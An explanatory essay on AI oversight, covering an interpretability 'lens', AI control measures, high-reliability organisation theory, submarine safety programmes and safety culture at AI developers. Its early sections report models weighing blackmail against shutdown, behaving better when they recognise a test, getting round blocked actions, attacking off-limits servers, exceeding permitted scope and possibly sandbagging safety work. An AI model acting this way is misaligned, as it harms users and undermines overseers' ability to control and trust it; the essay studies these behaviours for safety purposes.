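Interpretability research tries to work out what a model's internal activity means. If it succeeded, it would supply the missing translation between the numbers a developer can record and the properties it cares about. In July 2026, Anthropic researchers described a new method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Their "Jacobian lens" estimates which words a model is disposed to say, now or later, given its activity at a particular layer. For layer ℓ they calculate

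J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

which is the average effect that a small change in the layer's activity h_ℓ at position t would have on the final layer at the same position or a later one, t′. They average over a thousand prompts, so that the result reflects the model's general dispositions and not one particular text. J_ℓ is a matrix, and it does a job like that of Kalman's C: it turns part of the hidden state into something a person can read, in this case a ranked list of words.

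The researchers used the lens on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in an invented scenario where the model, working as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. As the model read the emails, before it had written anything, the lens showed words such as "leverage" and "threat", as well as "fake" and "fictional". The model did not attempt blackmail in any of the 180 runs, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test.

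The researchers then suppressed the model's internal representations of about two dozen words connected with testing and fiction. The model mentioned a test in only 3% of these runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180, or about 7%. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds, but in some its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test, so the original result of 0 in 180 was misleading.

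Counting only the runs in which the model says it recognises a test also seems insufficient. In about 52 of the original runs, the model did not mention a test, and none of those runs ended in blackmail. If it had taken the scenario as real in all 52, with a 7% chance of blackmail each time, the probability of no blackmail would be only about 2% (0.93⁵²). Either the model often recognised the test without saying so, or suppressing mentions of a test also changed its behaviour in some other way.

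The lens also worked on models that researchers had trained to misbehave. When one of these models received an ordinary request for a program to check credit card numbers, the lens showed "secretly" and "fraud" as the model began to answer. No such words appeared for a normal model. This is promising, but the researchers knew what was wrong with these models and could look for related words. A developer with an unfamiliar model would not know which words to look for, or whether a single word could express the problem.

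The lens is designed to find only concepts that match single tokens, and its readings from roughly the first third of the network are mostly noise. Anthropic explains in its summary that most of what a model does, such as using correct grammar or recalling simple facts, does not involve the representations the lens reads. The researchers warn that well-practised misbehaviour might also bypass these representations. An alarming reading is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a clean reading is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

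### Ways to act on a model

Good feedback is useful only if the developer can act on it. The most thorough way to do that is to train the model differently. OpenAI tested Sol and Astra without its product safeguards, and the results give some idea of how much behaviour can change between two models.

| Behaviour in tests | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retried or got round an action that a second model had blocked | 5% | 0% |
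| Looked for a way past a warning or access restriction | 64% | 19% |
| Attacked an off-limits server during a very hard hacking task | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unintended harmful outcome in simulated office work | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| The same, with written rules on when to ask for confirmation | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI changed its training at many stages, so the comparison cannot show which change helped. The improvement was also uneven. In the replayed Codex tasks, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials, even though most other kinds of flags became rarer. Training is a powerful but imprecise means of control. It is also slow, because the developer has to prepare it, run it and test the new model.

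Instructions take effect immediately. The confirmation rules in the last row cut Sol's rate of harmful outcomes by more than half but made little difference to Astra's. In AISI's hacking tests, Astra went outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention whether it could use the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out internet use more explicitly.

That is a large effect for a few words, and any company could get the benefit immediately. But someone has to think of the restriction in advance, and a rate of 2 in 500 (95% upper bound about 1.4%) is too high if one such attack could do serious damage. In a subset of runs that were more likely to go wrong, Astra often exceeded the scope even though it mentioned the scope every time.

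Access limits and shutdown do not depend on the model's cooperation in the same way. OpenAI encrypts Astra's weights and isolates the model more strictly than earlier ones. It also monitors all of the model's internal work with tools, and the monitoring system alerts staff who can stop a job. How much this helps depends on when they stop it.

### When a correct action comes too late

Suppose an agent starts copying a customer's 60,000 records to an attacker at 1,000 records a minute. The monitor raises an alarm after 20 minutes. Staff take 25 minutes to confirm that the alarm is genuine, a manager takes 15 to approve a shutdown, and the shutdown takes five. Everybody makes the right decision, but the shutdown saves none of the records, because the agent stops after 65 minutes and the last record left after 60.

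The monitor's alarm was correct, so a more accurate monitor would not have helped. If the engineer on duty had been allowed to stop the agent before investigating, the agent would have stopped after 25 minutes, with 35,000 records still safe. A program that cut the connection within a minute of the alarm would have saved 39,000. When they act faster, the engineer and the program will sometimes stop harmless work, but that is usually much less harmful than losing the records.

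Delay can also make a good correction harmful. Go back to the number that grows by 20% a step, and suppose an operator can now see it and subtract any amount from it. Each step, the operator subtracts 1.2 times the latest reading, which brings the number to zero at once. If the readings arrive one step late, the same policy gives

x(t + 1) = 1.2x(t) − 1.2x(t − 1)

If the number starts at 1 and the operator makes no correction at the first step, it goes to 1.2, 0.24, −1.15, −1.67, −0.62, 1.26 and 2.26, and the swings keep growing. The operator's rule is still right for the system's state one step earlier. A developer that tightened or loosened its filters each month in response to the previous month's complaints could, in principle, produce similar swings.

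### Can outside limits replace understanding?

Ashby's law of requisite variety seems to put another obstacle in the developer's way. Suppose a system faces D different disturbances, and its regulator has R possible responses. If any given response leads to a different outcome for each disturbance, then

number of outcomes ≥ D / R

A regulator that faces 12 disturbances and has three responses cannot reduce the number of possible outcomes below four. It needs at least 12 responses to produce the same good outcome every time. An AI agent can do millions of different things, and a reviewer who can only approve, reject or ask a colleague has three responses, which seems far too few to control the agent.

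But the law applies only if different disturbances require different responses. A reviewer who rejects every change to a database keeps it as it is, so one response can deal with a million different disturbances. The difficulty returns when the reviewer has to let good changes through, because that requires telling them from bad ones. A developer can avoid having to make this distinction, but the system will be less useful.

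One argument is that engineers can limit the damage a component can do without understanding it. In the two-number example, an engineer who could neither observe nor control the growing number might still fit a mechanical stop that kept it below 5. Bloomfield and Rushby, who prefer external checks to alignment, think such checks work much as they do in traditional systems when AI is one part of a product with plenty of conventional engineering, such as a self-driving car. They expect the checks to be much harder to apply to a general-purpose agent doing office work.

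The reply is strongest when the constraint is on what the model can access rather than on what it is trying to do, as with the database agent that works only on a copy. The agent must also be able to do its job without the forbidden access. An agent that tidies up records can work on a copy, but one that processes refunds as customers request them needs the live system.

The barrier must also withstand whatever the model can do to get through it, just as the mechanical stop must withstand whatever pushes against it. This used to be easy to assume, but OpenAI now says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A software barrier may contain a flaw that its designers missed and the model can find. Physically disconnecting a computer is safer than blocking its connections with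 software, but most customers want an agent that can connect to other systems.

Even a perfectly isolated model can affect the outside world through the work it produces. If it writes code that engineers install in a power station, the code passes through the barrier with their permission. A guard can reject code that crashes or opens a forbidden connection, but it may not recognise a subtle weakness in code that otherwise works. It may also fail to recognise when a model helping with safety research deliberately does it badly. In these cases the developer needs either to know something about the model's aims or to have an independent check on the work that is good enough to make those aims irrelevant.

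Today's developers can therefore enforce a constraint on a frontier model quite well if a strong barrier can implement it and still leave the model enough access to do its job. They cannot enforce "do not deliberately do this work badly" as confidently, and Astra's shorter reasoning has made compliance harder to check. Both kinds of constraint also depend on someone in the company to choose the barrier, pay for it and keep it in place when a customer asks for more access.

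## Are high-reliability organisations safe, or only reliable?

Every safeguard around a frontier model depends on people who maintain it and act on its warnings. In the mid-1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began to study organisations that seemed unusually good at this kind of work. The group included Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, and Karl Weick of the University of Texas soon joined them, as Roberts recounts in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*. They called their subjects high-reliability organisations. Leveson accepts that some of these organisations are very safe, but she doesn't think reliability is the reason.

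### What the Berkeley group saw

The researchers watched crews at work on two US aircraft carriers and in US air traffic control, and also studied electricity grids and nuclear power plants. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) describe flight operations at sea as the most extreme activity they studied.

Rochlin and colleagues expected an aircraft carrier, with its steep hierarchy, to run by the book with constant formal orders, and were surprised by how flexible the crew was in its daily work. Even the lowest-ranking sailor could abort a landing. Anyone who noticed a problem was responsible for it until they had solved it or handed it to someone who could. At least three people controlled the setting of the arresting gear, which stops a landing aircraft, and a senior officer oversaw them.

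The group credited the low error rate to habits like these. Leaders agreed that safety and performance were both top priorities. Crews made urgent decisions on the spot but kept a clear chain of command. They used simulations and stories to learn about accidents too serious to risk having, and they duplicated equipment and checks.

In *Organizing for High Reliability* (1999), Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld paid more attention to how people think. They listed five habits: preoccupation with failure (treating small errors as warnings), reluctance to simplify (looking for more than one explanation), sensitivity to operations (watching what is actually happening), commitment to resilience (preparing to recover from surprises), and deference to expertise (letting the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank).

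### Perrow's case that some accidents are inevitable

Charles Perrow drew a much gloomier conclusion from the accident at Three Mile Island, based on two properties of technology. In an interactively complex system, the parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. In a tightly coupled system, a change in one part spreads rapidly to many others, so operators have little time to respond. If a system has both properties, a few small failures can combine into an accident before anyone has understood the first one. Perrow thought that no amount of skill or good management could rule this out, and that people should not build such a system if an accident would be catastrophic.

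He also argued that extra safety equipment can backfire because it adds complexity. In 1966, part of the core of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan melted after a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an additional safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant.

The two schools were hard to test against each other. Scott Sagan, who sided with Perrow, collected accounts of alarming near misses with nuclear weapons, but no weapon had detonated by accident. A reader could conclude that the armed forces had been lucky or that their defences had worked well.

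### What the engineers reject in Perrow

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) try to settle the dispute with ideas from engineering. They agree with Perrow that complexity and tight coupling make accidents more likely, and that redundancy does not protect against design errors. But they reject his claim that accidents are inevitable in particular industries.

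Perrow placed whole industries on a chart of complexity and coupling. He put aircraft and nuclear weapons in the most dangerous quadrant and mining relatively low, although commercial aircraft seldom crash and mining has always been dangerous. He admitted in a footnote that he might have inferred how tightly coupled some systems were from how often they had accidents, which would make the argument circular.

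The chart also leaves out the harm an accident could cause. A bakery can be as complex as a chemical plant, but it can't release a toxic cloud. Perrow's definition of an accident has a similar gap. It requires damage to the system itself, so an event that killed hundreds of people but damaged no equipment would not count as an accident.

Leveson and colleagues' most important objection is that engineers choose how tightly to couple a system. Air traffic control could be very tightly coupled, but its designers divided the sky into sectors and kept aircraft far apart, so controllers usually have time to correct a mistake. Spacecraft designers also prefer loose coupling, although Perrow put space missions among the tightly coupled systems. Redundancy is only one way to improve safety, and some of the others, such as removing a hazard, make a system simpler. These designs are often more expensive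 or less efficient, so their use depends on how much money or efficiency people will give up for safety.

The accident record is weaker evidence against Perrow than Leveson and colleagues suggest. By the 3/n rule, 60 years without an accidental nuclear detonation are compatible with an annual chance as high as 5%. An accident can be inevitable in the long run and still be rare. But if Perrow's claim means only that an accident will happen eventually, no safety record could refute it. The engineers' point about design choices does not depend on the record, and it offers an alternative to abandoning the technology.

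### What they reject in high-reliability research

Leveson and colleagues mainly object that the Berkeley tradition treats reliability as safety. They read its phrase "culture of reliability" as assuming that accidents won't happen if every person and component works reliably. The Mars Polar Lander is one counterexample, and they give another in the Chernobyl reactor design, whose plants have a calculated mean time between failures of 10,000 years.

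On an aircraft carrier, safety and reliability can conflict. The Navy could reduce landing accidents by landing aircraft more slowly, only in perfect weather, and only with its most experienced pilots, but it would then be much worse at preparing crews for combat.

They also argue that the researchers studied unusually favourable cases. La Porte and a colleague, Paula Consolini, had written that people in these organisations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", and that their technical processes were relatively stable. Air traffic control had hardly changed in 30 years, and aircraft carriers had seen only a few major changes in nearly 75 years, the largest being the arrival of jets. Standard safety methods work fairly well when people understand their systems so completely.

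NASA, by contrast, would never have launched the space shuttle if it had waited for full knowledge. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) reports that engineers had known for two decades that foam broke off the shuttle's external tank at launch, but still did not fully understand why. The shuttle had more than 4,000 components whose failure could destroy it, and at any time NASA was flying it with over 3,000 waivers for problems it had not completely resolved.

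The carriers also had fewer conflicts between goals. The researchers observed them in peacetime, when officers could cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. A delay does much more harm in a war or a competitive market. Before the Columbia accident, NASA managers said that safety came first, but the agency gave shuttle employees screensavers that counted down the seconds to a deadline for the International Space Station.

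Such pressure may not even save much time. When Leveson and colleagues modelled NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, attempts to speed up development improved the schedule by less than 2%, mainly because they caused more rework. They also made the design much less safe. An early emphasis on safety improved both schedule and budget. These results depend on the model's assumptions, so they don't prove that haste always fails.

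A more basic problem is that the researchers selected organisations with good records and then described their habits, so we can't tell from their work how many organisations with bad records have the same habits. If most refineries that explode also duplicate their checks, duplicated checks cannot explain why aircraft carriers do well.

Duplication can also fail outright when the same mistake affects every copy, as happens when checks share a wrong requirement. A Lockheed L-1011 flying out of Miami lost oil pressure in all three engines because mechanics had left the sealing rings off the oil plugs.

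### When a good local decision is dangerous

The Berkeley researchers admired organisations that let the people closest to a problem decide. Leveson and colleagues agree that this is sometimes necessary, but they think its success on aircraft carriers depends on special conditions. A sailor can abort a landing without knowing what the rest of the fleet is doing, because there is usually little other traffic and flying on is almost always safer than making a bad landing. Sailors also have the authority only to stop a landing, not to order a pilot to land.

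Abandoning a landing at a busy airport can create a new danger. Pilots have done so for good reasons and then come too close to aircraft taking off from a crossing runway. Better judgement would not solve the problem, because the pilot cannot see all the traffic. The airport needs different procedures or runways that make abandoning a landing safe.

Decisions can also combine badly over months or years. Leveson and colleagues illustrate this with Jens Rasmussen's analysis of the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry accident. Separate groups designed the ship and the harbour, managed cargo and passengers, set the timetable and operated the ferry. Each group made decisions that seemed reasonable given what it knew, but did not see how they would interact with the other groups' decisions. A culture in which everyone takes responsibility for their own problems could leave this one unsolved, because it did not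 belong to any one group.

### How well do the defenders answer?

Roberts classed an organisation as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but did not. She therefore used "reliability" to mean avoiding catastrophe, which is close to what Leveson calls safety, so the dispute over whether high-reliability scholars confuse the two is partly about terminology. For example, both sides want an operator to break a rule when doing so prevents an accident, but high-reliability scholars call that operator reliable, while Dulac and colleagues call the operator unreliable but safe.

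Roberts's definition has a different weakness. Dulac and colleagues point out that in most hazardous work, something could go wrong at any second. A day has 86,400 seconds, so an organisation with one catastrophe a day could claim to have avoided 86,399 and still qualify as highly reliable. They propose comparing accident rates for a particular activity over the same period of operation instead. They say carrier landings have a high accident rate compared with many other high-risk activities, but they give no figures.

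The word "reliability" also matters when managers apply the research. A manager who wants more reliability may buy backups and enforce procedures more strictly, even where a procedure is wrong.

The 1987 study and the critics seem to disagree about stability, but they mean different kinds of change. Rochlin and colleagues called the carrier's environment the "least stable" of those they had studied, with the greatest tension between safety and efficiency. The weather, the deck and the pace of work on a carrier can change by the minute, while its catapults and landing gear stay much the same for years. A crew can get very good at handling the minute-by-minute changes because it has time to practise on familiar equipment.

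The same distinction helps assess the claim that these organisations have nearly full knowledge. Rochlin and colleagues wrote that no one person, on or off the ship, can know every task needed to fly the aircraft safely. A carrier is therefore more complex than the critics imply. But different crew members know different tasks, and good communication can combine their knowledge. Communication could not have explained the shuttle's foam, because nobody at NASA had the explanation.

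The Berkeley scholars were describing exceptions to Perrow's theory that needed an explanation, and they didn't claim to have proved him wrong either. In the 1998 reprint of their article, Rochlin and colleagues grant that the idea of "normal" accidents appears to be well grounded in both experience and theory.

A high-reliability organisation can also stop being one quickly. APSF (2003), the newsletter of a foundation for safety in anaesthesia, discusses the US submarine Greeneville, where two crew members did not question their commanding officer's actions although their jobs required it. It concludes that the culture of reliability disappeared within hours. This would be an empty excuse if the accident were the only evidence that the culture had changed. The crew members' silence is separate evidence, but the theory can help prevent accidents only if investigators look for such signs beforehand.

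The newsletter also argues that a naval battle group behaves reliably only if all its ships and aircraft squadrons act together. So the defenders had recognised that good work in each unit is not enough, though they relied mainly on open communication to connect the units. Leveson would also redesign the units so that their decisions interfere less with each other.

The objection about selecting only successful organisations is harder to answer. Bourrier (2011), in *The legacy of the theory of high reliability organizations*, credits ethnographic methods with renewing the study of high-risk organisations. Watching people on an ordinary day can reveal habits that an accident report would miss. This is a good way to find explanations for a safety record, but it cannot show which one is correct.

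### Safety-II and learning from success

In *Safety-III*, Leveson compares her approach with high-reliability practice and with Erik Hollnagel's Safety-II. Hollnagel says that traditional safety work, which he calls Safety-I, tries to make as few things as possible go wrong. Under Safety-II, an organisation tries to make as many things as possible go right. Its investigators start with how people normally do a job, then ask how ordinary variations in that work could have led to a loss of control.

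Leveson replies that Safety-I is a caricature, and she had already written in 2020 that it bears little or no resemblance to anything safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. Hospitals, for instance, sterilise their instruments without waiting for an outbreak. She also finds "going right" too vague to guide anyone. The chemical plant that leaked while filling every order was "going right" by that measure.

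Leveson's strongest objection is that people learn little from success about the limits of safe behaviour. She thinks they usually discover those limits only by crossing them. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, treated hundreds of patients before a design flaw and a gradual change in how operators worked led to a massive overdose. Each successful treatment gave the staff another reason to trust the machine, but no information about how close they were to triggering the flaw.

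However, one of Leveson's own cases partly supports Hollnagel. A hospital introduced a new kind of surgery that required a particular drug beforehand. The nurse had never given the drug in similar cases, and no harm had followed. Nobody told her that the new procedure was different. The drug did not come up in the usual handover between doctor and nurse, and everyone assumed that somebody else was giving it. After this had happened three times, the hospital investigated using Leveson's methods.

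To explain the omission, an investigator has to understand how the staff normally divided the work and why that had always been good enough, much as Hollnagel recommends. But to find the problem in advance, somebody had to ask what the new surgery would change. Watching earlier operations could not have revealed it, because those patients had not needed the drug.

Leveson and Hollnagel agree that workers must be able to adapt. Leveson adds that the system must make this possible by ensuring that they can tell when something is wrong, get accurate information in time, and intervene. At the Fukushima nuclear plant, the tsunami flooded electrical equipment in the basement, and the operators lost their instruments and the means to intervene. They were highly trained and tried to respond, but mindfulness could not make up for the loss of power.

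She also says that organisations that followed the principles of high-reliability theory "religiously" have had some of the worst accidents of the past 30 years, and cites the Texas City refinery explosion and the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. These disasters suggest that a company's claim to be a high-reliability organisation should not reassure a regulator very much. But two disasters are too few to show that the principles cause accidents, and a company can use the theory's terms without following its practices.

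### What carries over to frontier developers

Frontier developers are more like NASA with the shuttle than like air traffic control. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and Opus 5.5 two months later, so staff have little time to learn one model's behaviour before the next release. Developers' technical knowledge is also incomplete. OpenAI, for example, is uncertain about Astra's reasoning. Preoccupation with failure is still a good habit, but staff may learn little about a new model from a near miss with its predecessor. Deference to expertise also helps less when nobody is an expert on the model's aims.

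The distinction between reliability and safety also matters more for AI than for aircraft carriers, because everyone on deck knows what a good landing looks like, while developers have no complete list of what an agent must not do. They can therefore learn little about harm that the rules do not cover by measuring how consistently their staff and models follow those rules.

Local judgement can fill some of these gaps, but only if people can see enough of the system. In the earlier clash between two teams' exceptions, both teams relied on an out-of-date register, so more conscientious staff would not have prevented it.

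The carrier practice most worth copying is the sailor's right to abort a landing. Carlucci and colleagues found that nobody at their generic developer had clear authority to narrow a model's deployment. A developer could fill this gap by giving any engineer on duty a similar right to stop an agent or remove a permission, and requiring the release board's approval to restart the agent or restore the permission. The engineer could act without understanding the model's aims or proving that anything was wrong.

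Stopping must also be safe. Abandoning a landing is usually safe on an aircraft carrier, but sometimes isn't at a busy airport. An AI agent that stops halfway through moving a customer's records could leave some of them in neither database. Engineers can prevent this with transactions, a standard technique that makes a group of changes take effect together or not at all. An agent that runs a power grid would be much harder to stop safely, which is a reason to be slower to give an agent that job.

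Developers can also act on Perrow's warning about tight coupling without accepting that an accident is inevitable. If every customer switches to a new model on the same day, a new fault reaches all of them at once. Releasing the model to 1% of customers for the first week would limit the damage from any fault that appears within that week. It would not catch problems that take longer to appear, or a model that behaves well until it has more access.

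Both measures cost money. Engineers who have the right to stop an agent will use it only if they expect their managers to support them when a stop turns out to be unnecessary, and that depends partly on the company's safety culture.

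## Does safety culture come from attitudes or from the control structure?

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson defines safety culture as the shared values and assumptions on which people base their decisions about safety. People who blame an accident on a company's safety culture often use the term less precisely, to mean that its staff did not care enough. Leveson follows Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist who divided culture into three layers. The top layer is what a visitor can see, such as posters and ceremonies. Below it are the organisation's stated rules and values. The deepest layer is the assumptions people act on, which they may never have put into words.

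The layers can contradict one another. *Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (Leveson, Barrett et al., 2005) says that NASA had always set high expectations for safety, but political pressure and unrealistic goals sometimes kept its practices from meeting them. Managers then dismissed credible warnings without investigating them properly, which the paper calls a "culture of denial".

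### What Leveson thinks shapes it

Leveson thinks people form their assumptions about safety mainly from how the organisation treats them. An engineer who reports a problem might see the launch date move and learn that reports matter, or get no reply and learn that they don't, even if posters on the wall encourage reporting. Responsibilities, authority, feedback and rewards therefore shape the culture more than speeches do. Leveson and colleagues say that "sloganeering" is not enough, and that attempts to change a culture without changing its environment are doomed.

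They are nearly as critical of changing the control structure without changing the culture. New policies and job descriptions may lower risk for a while, but people will probably undo them over time if their shared values stay the same. NASA added organisational protections after the Challenger accident, but these slowly decayed, and the same pressure to perform contributed to the loss of Columbia in 2003.

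Leveson holds that both structure and attitudes matter, and STAMP treats culture as one of the controls. Her practical advice gives structure priority because a chief executive can change who approves exceptions to a safety rule within a week, but cannot order anyone to believe something.

### The US Navy's submarine programme

Leveson devotes a chapter of her book to SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which she presents as a success. The nuclear submarine Thresher sank during a deep test dive on 10 April 1963, killing all 129 people on board. The Navy's inquiry concluded that a pipe joint had probably burst in the engine room. Seawater then sprayed onto electrical equipment and the reactor shut down. The crew tried to surface by blowing water out of the ballast tanks, but the system for doing this was inadequate.

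Rear Admiral Paul Sullivan told Congress in 2003 that the Thresher had about 3,000 brazed joints exposed to full sea pressure. During her last stay in the shipyard, workers had tested 145 of them with a new ultrasonic method, on condition that the tests did not delay the ship. About 14% were below standard. If the untested joints were no better, more than 400 were substandard when she sailed.

The Navy set up SUBSAFE later that year. The programme covers only the parts of a submarine that keep water out or help it recover from flooding. As Leveson describes it, three groups share authority over those parts:

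- The programme manager answers for cost, schedule and performance.
- An independent technical authority sets the standards and decides which designs and repairs are acceptable. The manager may choose only among those.
- A separate safety and quality office checks that the work meets the standards.

A manager who is behind schedule cannot waive a requirement alone, and the engineers who could waive it are not responsible for the schedule.

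The Navy also accepts only "objective quality evidence" when it certifies a submarine. This means statements of fact, based on observations, measurements or tests, that somebody else can verify. Even a good weld does not qualify without a record. Leveson notes that the rule generally excludes probabilistic risk assessments, because nobody can verify their figures. The rule also puts the burden of proof on those who want to sail. By contrast, on the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers who opposed the launch felt they had to prove it was unsafe.

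According to Sullivan, the Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or about one every three years. It has never lost one that SUBSAFE had certified. The Scorpion sank in 1968 with 99 men aboard, but it was not certified, and Sullivan said the evidence pointed to a cause that SUBSAFE would not have addressed.

This record is too good to be luck. At the old rate, the Navy would have expected about 13 losses in the 40 years before Sullivan spoke, and the probability of none would have been about one in 600,000 (exp(−13.3)). But the old rate includes primitive boats from the First World War, and shipbuilders have learned a great deal since then. The separation of powers cannot explain the whole record either. By Sullivan's account, the Navy made the safety and quality office independent only in 1985, after it had begun to worry about discipline in the programme, and by then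 the clean record was already more than 20 years old.

SUBSAFE supplements its rules with yearly staff training that retells the 1963 loss of the Thresher, so that people born since then understand why the paperwork exists. The training is a form of exhortation, but the program also has the authority to refuse certification.

### A simulation of NASA's new safety authority

The Columbia accident investigators wanted NASA to have something similar. In a transcript published by the US Department of Energy, a speaker explaining their findings says that a separate authority over waivers creates a balance of power, and that this had worked well in the Navy, particularly with SUBSAFE. NASA created an Independent Technical Authority, in which senior engineers called technical warrant holders would make the decisions, with help from "trusted agents" who also worked on the projects.

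NASA asked Leveson's group to help assess the plan. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) begins with a hazard analysis. The group considered four ways the authority could go wrong: it could approve something unsafe, forbid something safe, decide too slowly, or decide well without affecting what NASA built and flew. They applied these to each part of the organisation and listed 250 risks.

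They then built a simulation from nine linked models, covering the authority itself, the level of risk, the shuttle's ageing, launch rates, safety budgets, staff skills, the quality of safety work, learning from incidents, and managers' views of the programme's success. Each model affected others from month to month. For example, more launches raised managers' expectations, which increased the pressure to launch.

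The team ran the simulation 200 times, randomly varying the inputs that described the authority by up to 30% in either direction. The runs followed two patterns. In more than 75% of them, the authority quickly gained credibility, then lost a little as people came to see safety as a solved problem and moved resources elsewhere. Risk still stayed low for a long time. In the example the team describes, a serious accident or incident came only around month 850, when the shuttle and its facilities were very old.

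In the other runs, the authority's credibility rose, soon fell, and eventually reached its lowest level. Dulac and colleagues attribute this to combinations of conditions such as shortages of money, staff and support. Past a tipping point, the decline reinforced itself. Accidents then made safety urgent again and brought in more resources, but by then the authority had lost too much credibility to use them well. Its overloaded staff issued many waivers to keep the shuttle flying.

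To illustrate the overload with made-up numbers, suppose the authority can investigate 20 problems a month and 24 arrive. The backlog grows by four a month. If the staff hurry and a quarter of their 20 solutions don't last, five old problems return each month and the backlog grows by nine. The authority can keep pace by working faster only up to a point, beyond which working faster creates more work.

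The simulation also suggested that the number of waivers is a poor early warning sign, because it rose noticeably only once risk was already climbing fast. The number of problems under investigation responded sooner. Another promising sign was whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers, since employees know which jobs carry prestige. The team also found that schedule pressure could still reach the authority under the plan. The warrant holders had their own budgets and managers, but the trusted agents who supplied much of their information did not.

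The 75% figure depends on the choice of 30% and on equations drawn from interviews, accident reports and Leveson's long experience of NASA, so it is not a forecast. Month 850 is almost 71 years into the simulation, while the real shuttle flew for 30. The team also put complacency into the equations, so its appearance in the results cannot confirm that complacency is what erodes safety programmes. The simulation is more useful for comparing runs. All 200 had the same organisation chart, but the authority thrived in some and collapsed in others. A developer that copies SUBSAFE's three boxes, but not the budget and standing of the people in them, could see its own safety authority collapse.

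### Can anyone engineer a culture?

Leveson and colleagues hypothesize that safety culture "can be modeled, analyzed and engineered just like physical systems". Susan Silbey, a sociologist also at MIT, rejects this idea in *Taming Prometheus* (2009). She distinguishes three views of safety culture. Some people treat it as a set of attitudes that cause safe or unsafe behaviour, and others as something managers can engineer. Silbey prefers the third view, that culture emerges from what people do together and is too indeterminate to be a tool for preventing accidents.

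Silbey's objection is partly about power. Organisations tend to measure safety culture through the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, often those with the least authority. A campaign that tells operators to speak up can make them responsible for safety while their managers still decide the schedule. Silbey wants researchers to study the conflicts of interest and inequalities of authority that talk of a shared culture tends to hide.

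Safety culture also depends partly on how people interpret rules. Two teams may use the same approval form but differ on whether the second signature is a serious check or a formality.

Kroll and colleagues apply a related criticism to AI. They warn of "no bad news" cultures, permanent rush, and symbolic compliance, in which people carry out risk management activities for their own sake without reducing any risk. They think organisations can improve safety but never solve it, so it needs continual effort and repair. They also admire the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who explained the Challenger accident by the "normalization of deviance", in which people gradually came to accept warning signs as normal. Leveson's group, by contrast, complained in 2005 that Vaughan's theory oversimplified the engineering and offered little practical guidance.

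The two sides are closer than this makes them sound. Kroll and colleagues draw heavily on Leveson, and several of their remedies are structural: senior posts for safety staff, traceable decisions, and rewards for the "curmudgeons" who keep finding fault. Leveson's group says that NASA has many subcultures and that attempts to change a single "NASA safety culture" will fail. It also says that "control" need not mean military command. Both sides deny that better attitudes among junior staff would be enough, and both expect a new structure to decay if the pressures around it stay the same.

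Leveson's group and Silbey still disagree about prediction. If Leveson's group is right, engineers who understand an organisation well enough can predict which changes will last. Silbey would expect people to reinterpret the changes in ways that no model had predicted.

NASA's experience in 2005 fits both views. *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* (Harwood, 2005) reported that in August, seven of the 26 members of the panel overseeing the shuttle's return to flight described "persistent cultural symptoms". They blamed poor leadership and saw an erosion of engineering rigour. The other 19 members did not sign the criticism. At a NASA conference the same year, covered by SpaceNews, a technical assistant told managers that the changes had not reached people below management, who may not have had a chance to take part. Silbey could cite this to argue that nobody can install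 a culture from above. Leveson could reply that her group had warned against superficial fixes, and that two and a half years is not long.

### One former employee's account of OpenAI

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after three and a half years and published an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026 saying that OpenAI's culture was broken. According to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*, he says he oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks.

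Robinson blames the way OpenAI works rather than careless people. He calls his former colleagues smart and hard-working, and says they "try to make good choices", in a passage quoted by Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*. OpenAI calls its method "iterative deployment": it releases a system, then strengthens the safeguards as it finds problems. In WBOI's interview *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture* (2026), Robinson said that this worked well for chatbots but not for agents that act in the world.

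In STAMP's terms, iterative deployment is a control loop whose feedback arrives after the harm. That is tolerable when each mistake is small and reversible, but Leveson's objection to learning from success applies when a single mistake could be disastrous.

His account also includes attitudes. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* quotes him as saying that humility is needed now, but does not come naturally to people "who have succeeded through their extreme confidence". It also reports that he felt he should have stayed to fight for a fundamental change, but thought this next to impossible at the company's pace. The lack of humility and time probably reinforce each other.

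He wants AI companies to learn from nuclear plants and airports, where layers of safeguards stop one person's mistake from causing a disaster. His example is a tired aircraft mechanic who ticks the wrong box. Extra layers are better at catching an error like that than a mistake every layer shares, so the planning he also asks for may matter more than redundancy. Wprost's *Ekspert od bezpieczeństwa OpenAI. „Firmy budujące AI są dalece niewystarczająco ostrożne”*, a Polish report on the essay, adds that he sees too few aviation and nuclear safety specialists at OpenAI.

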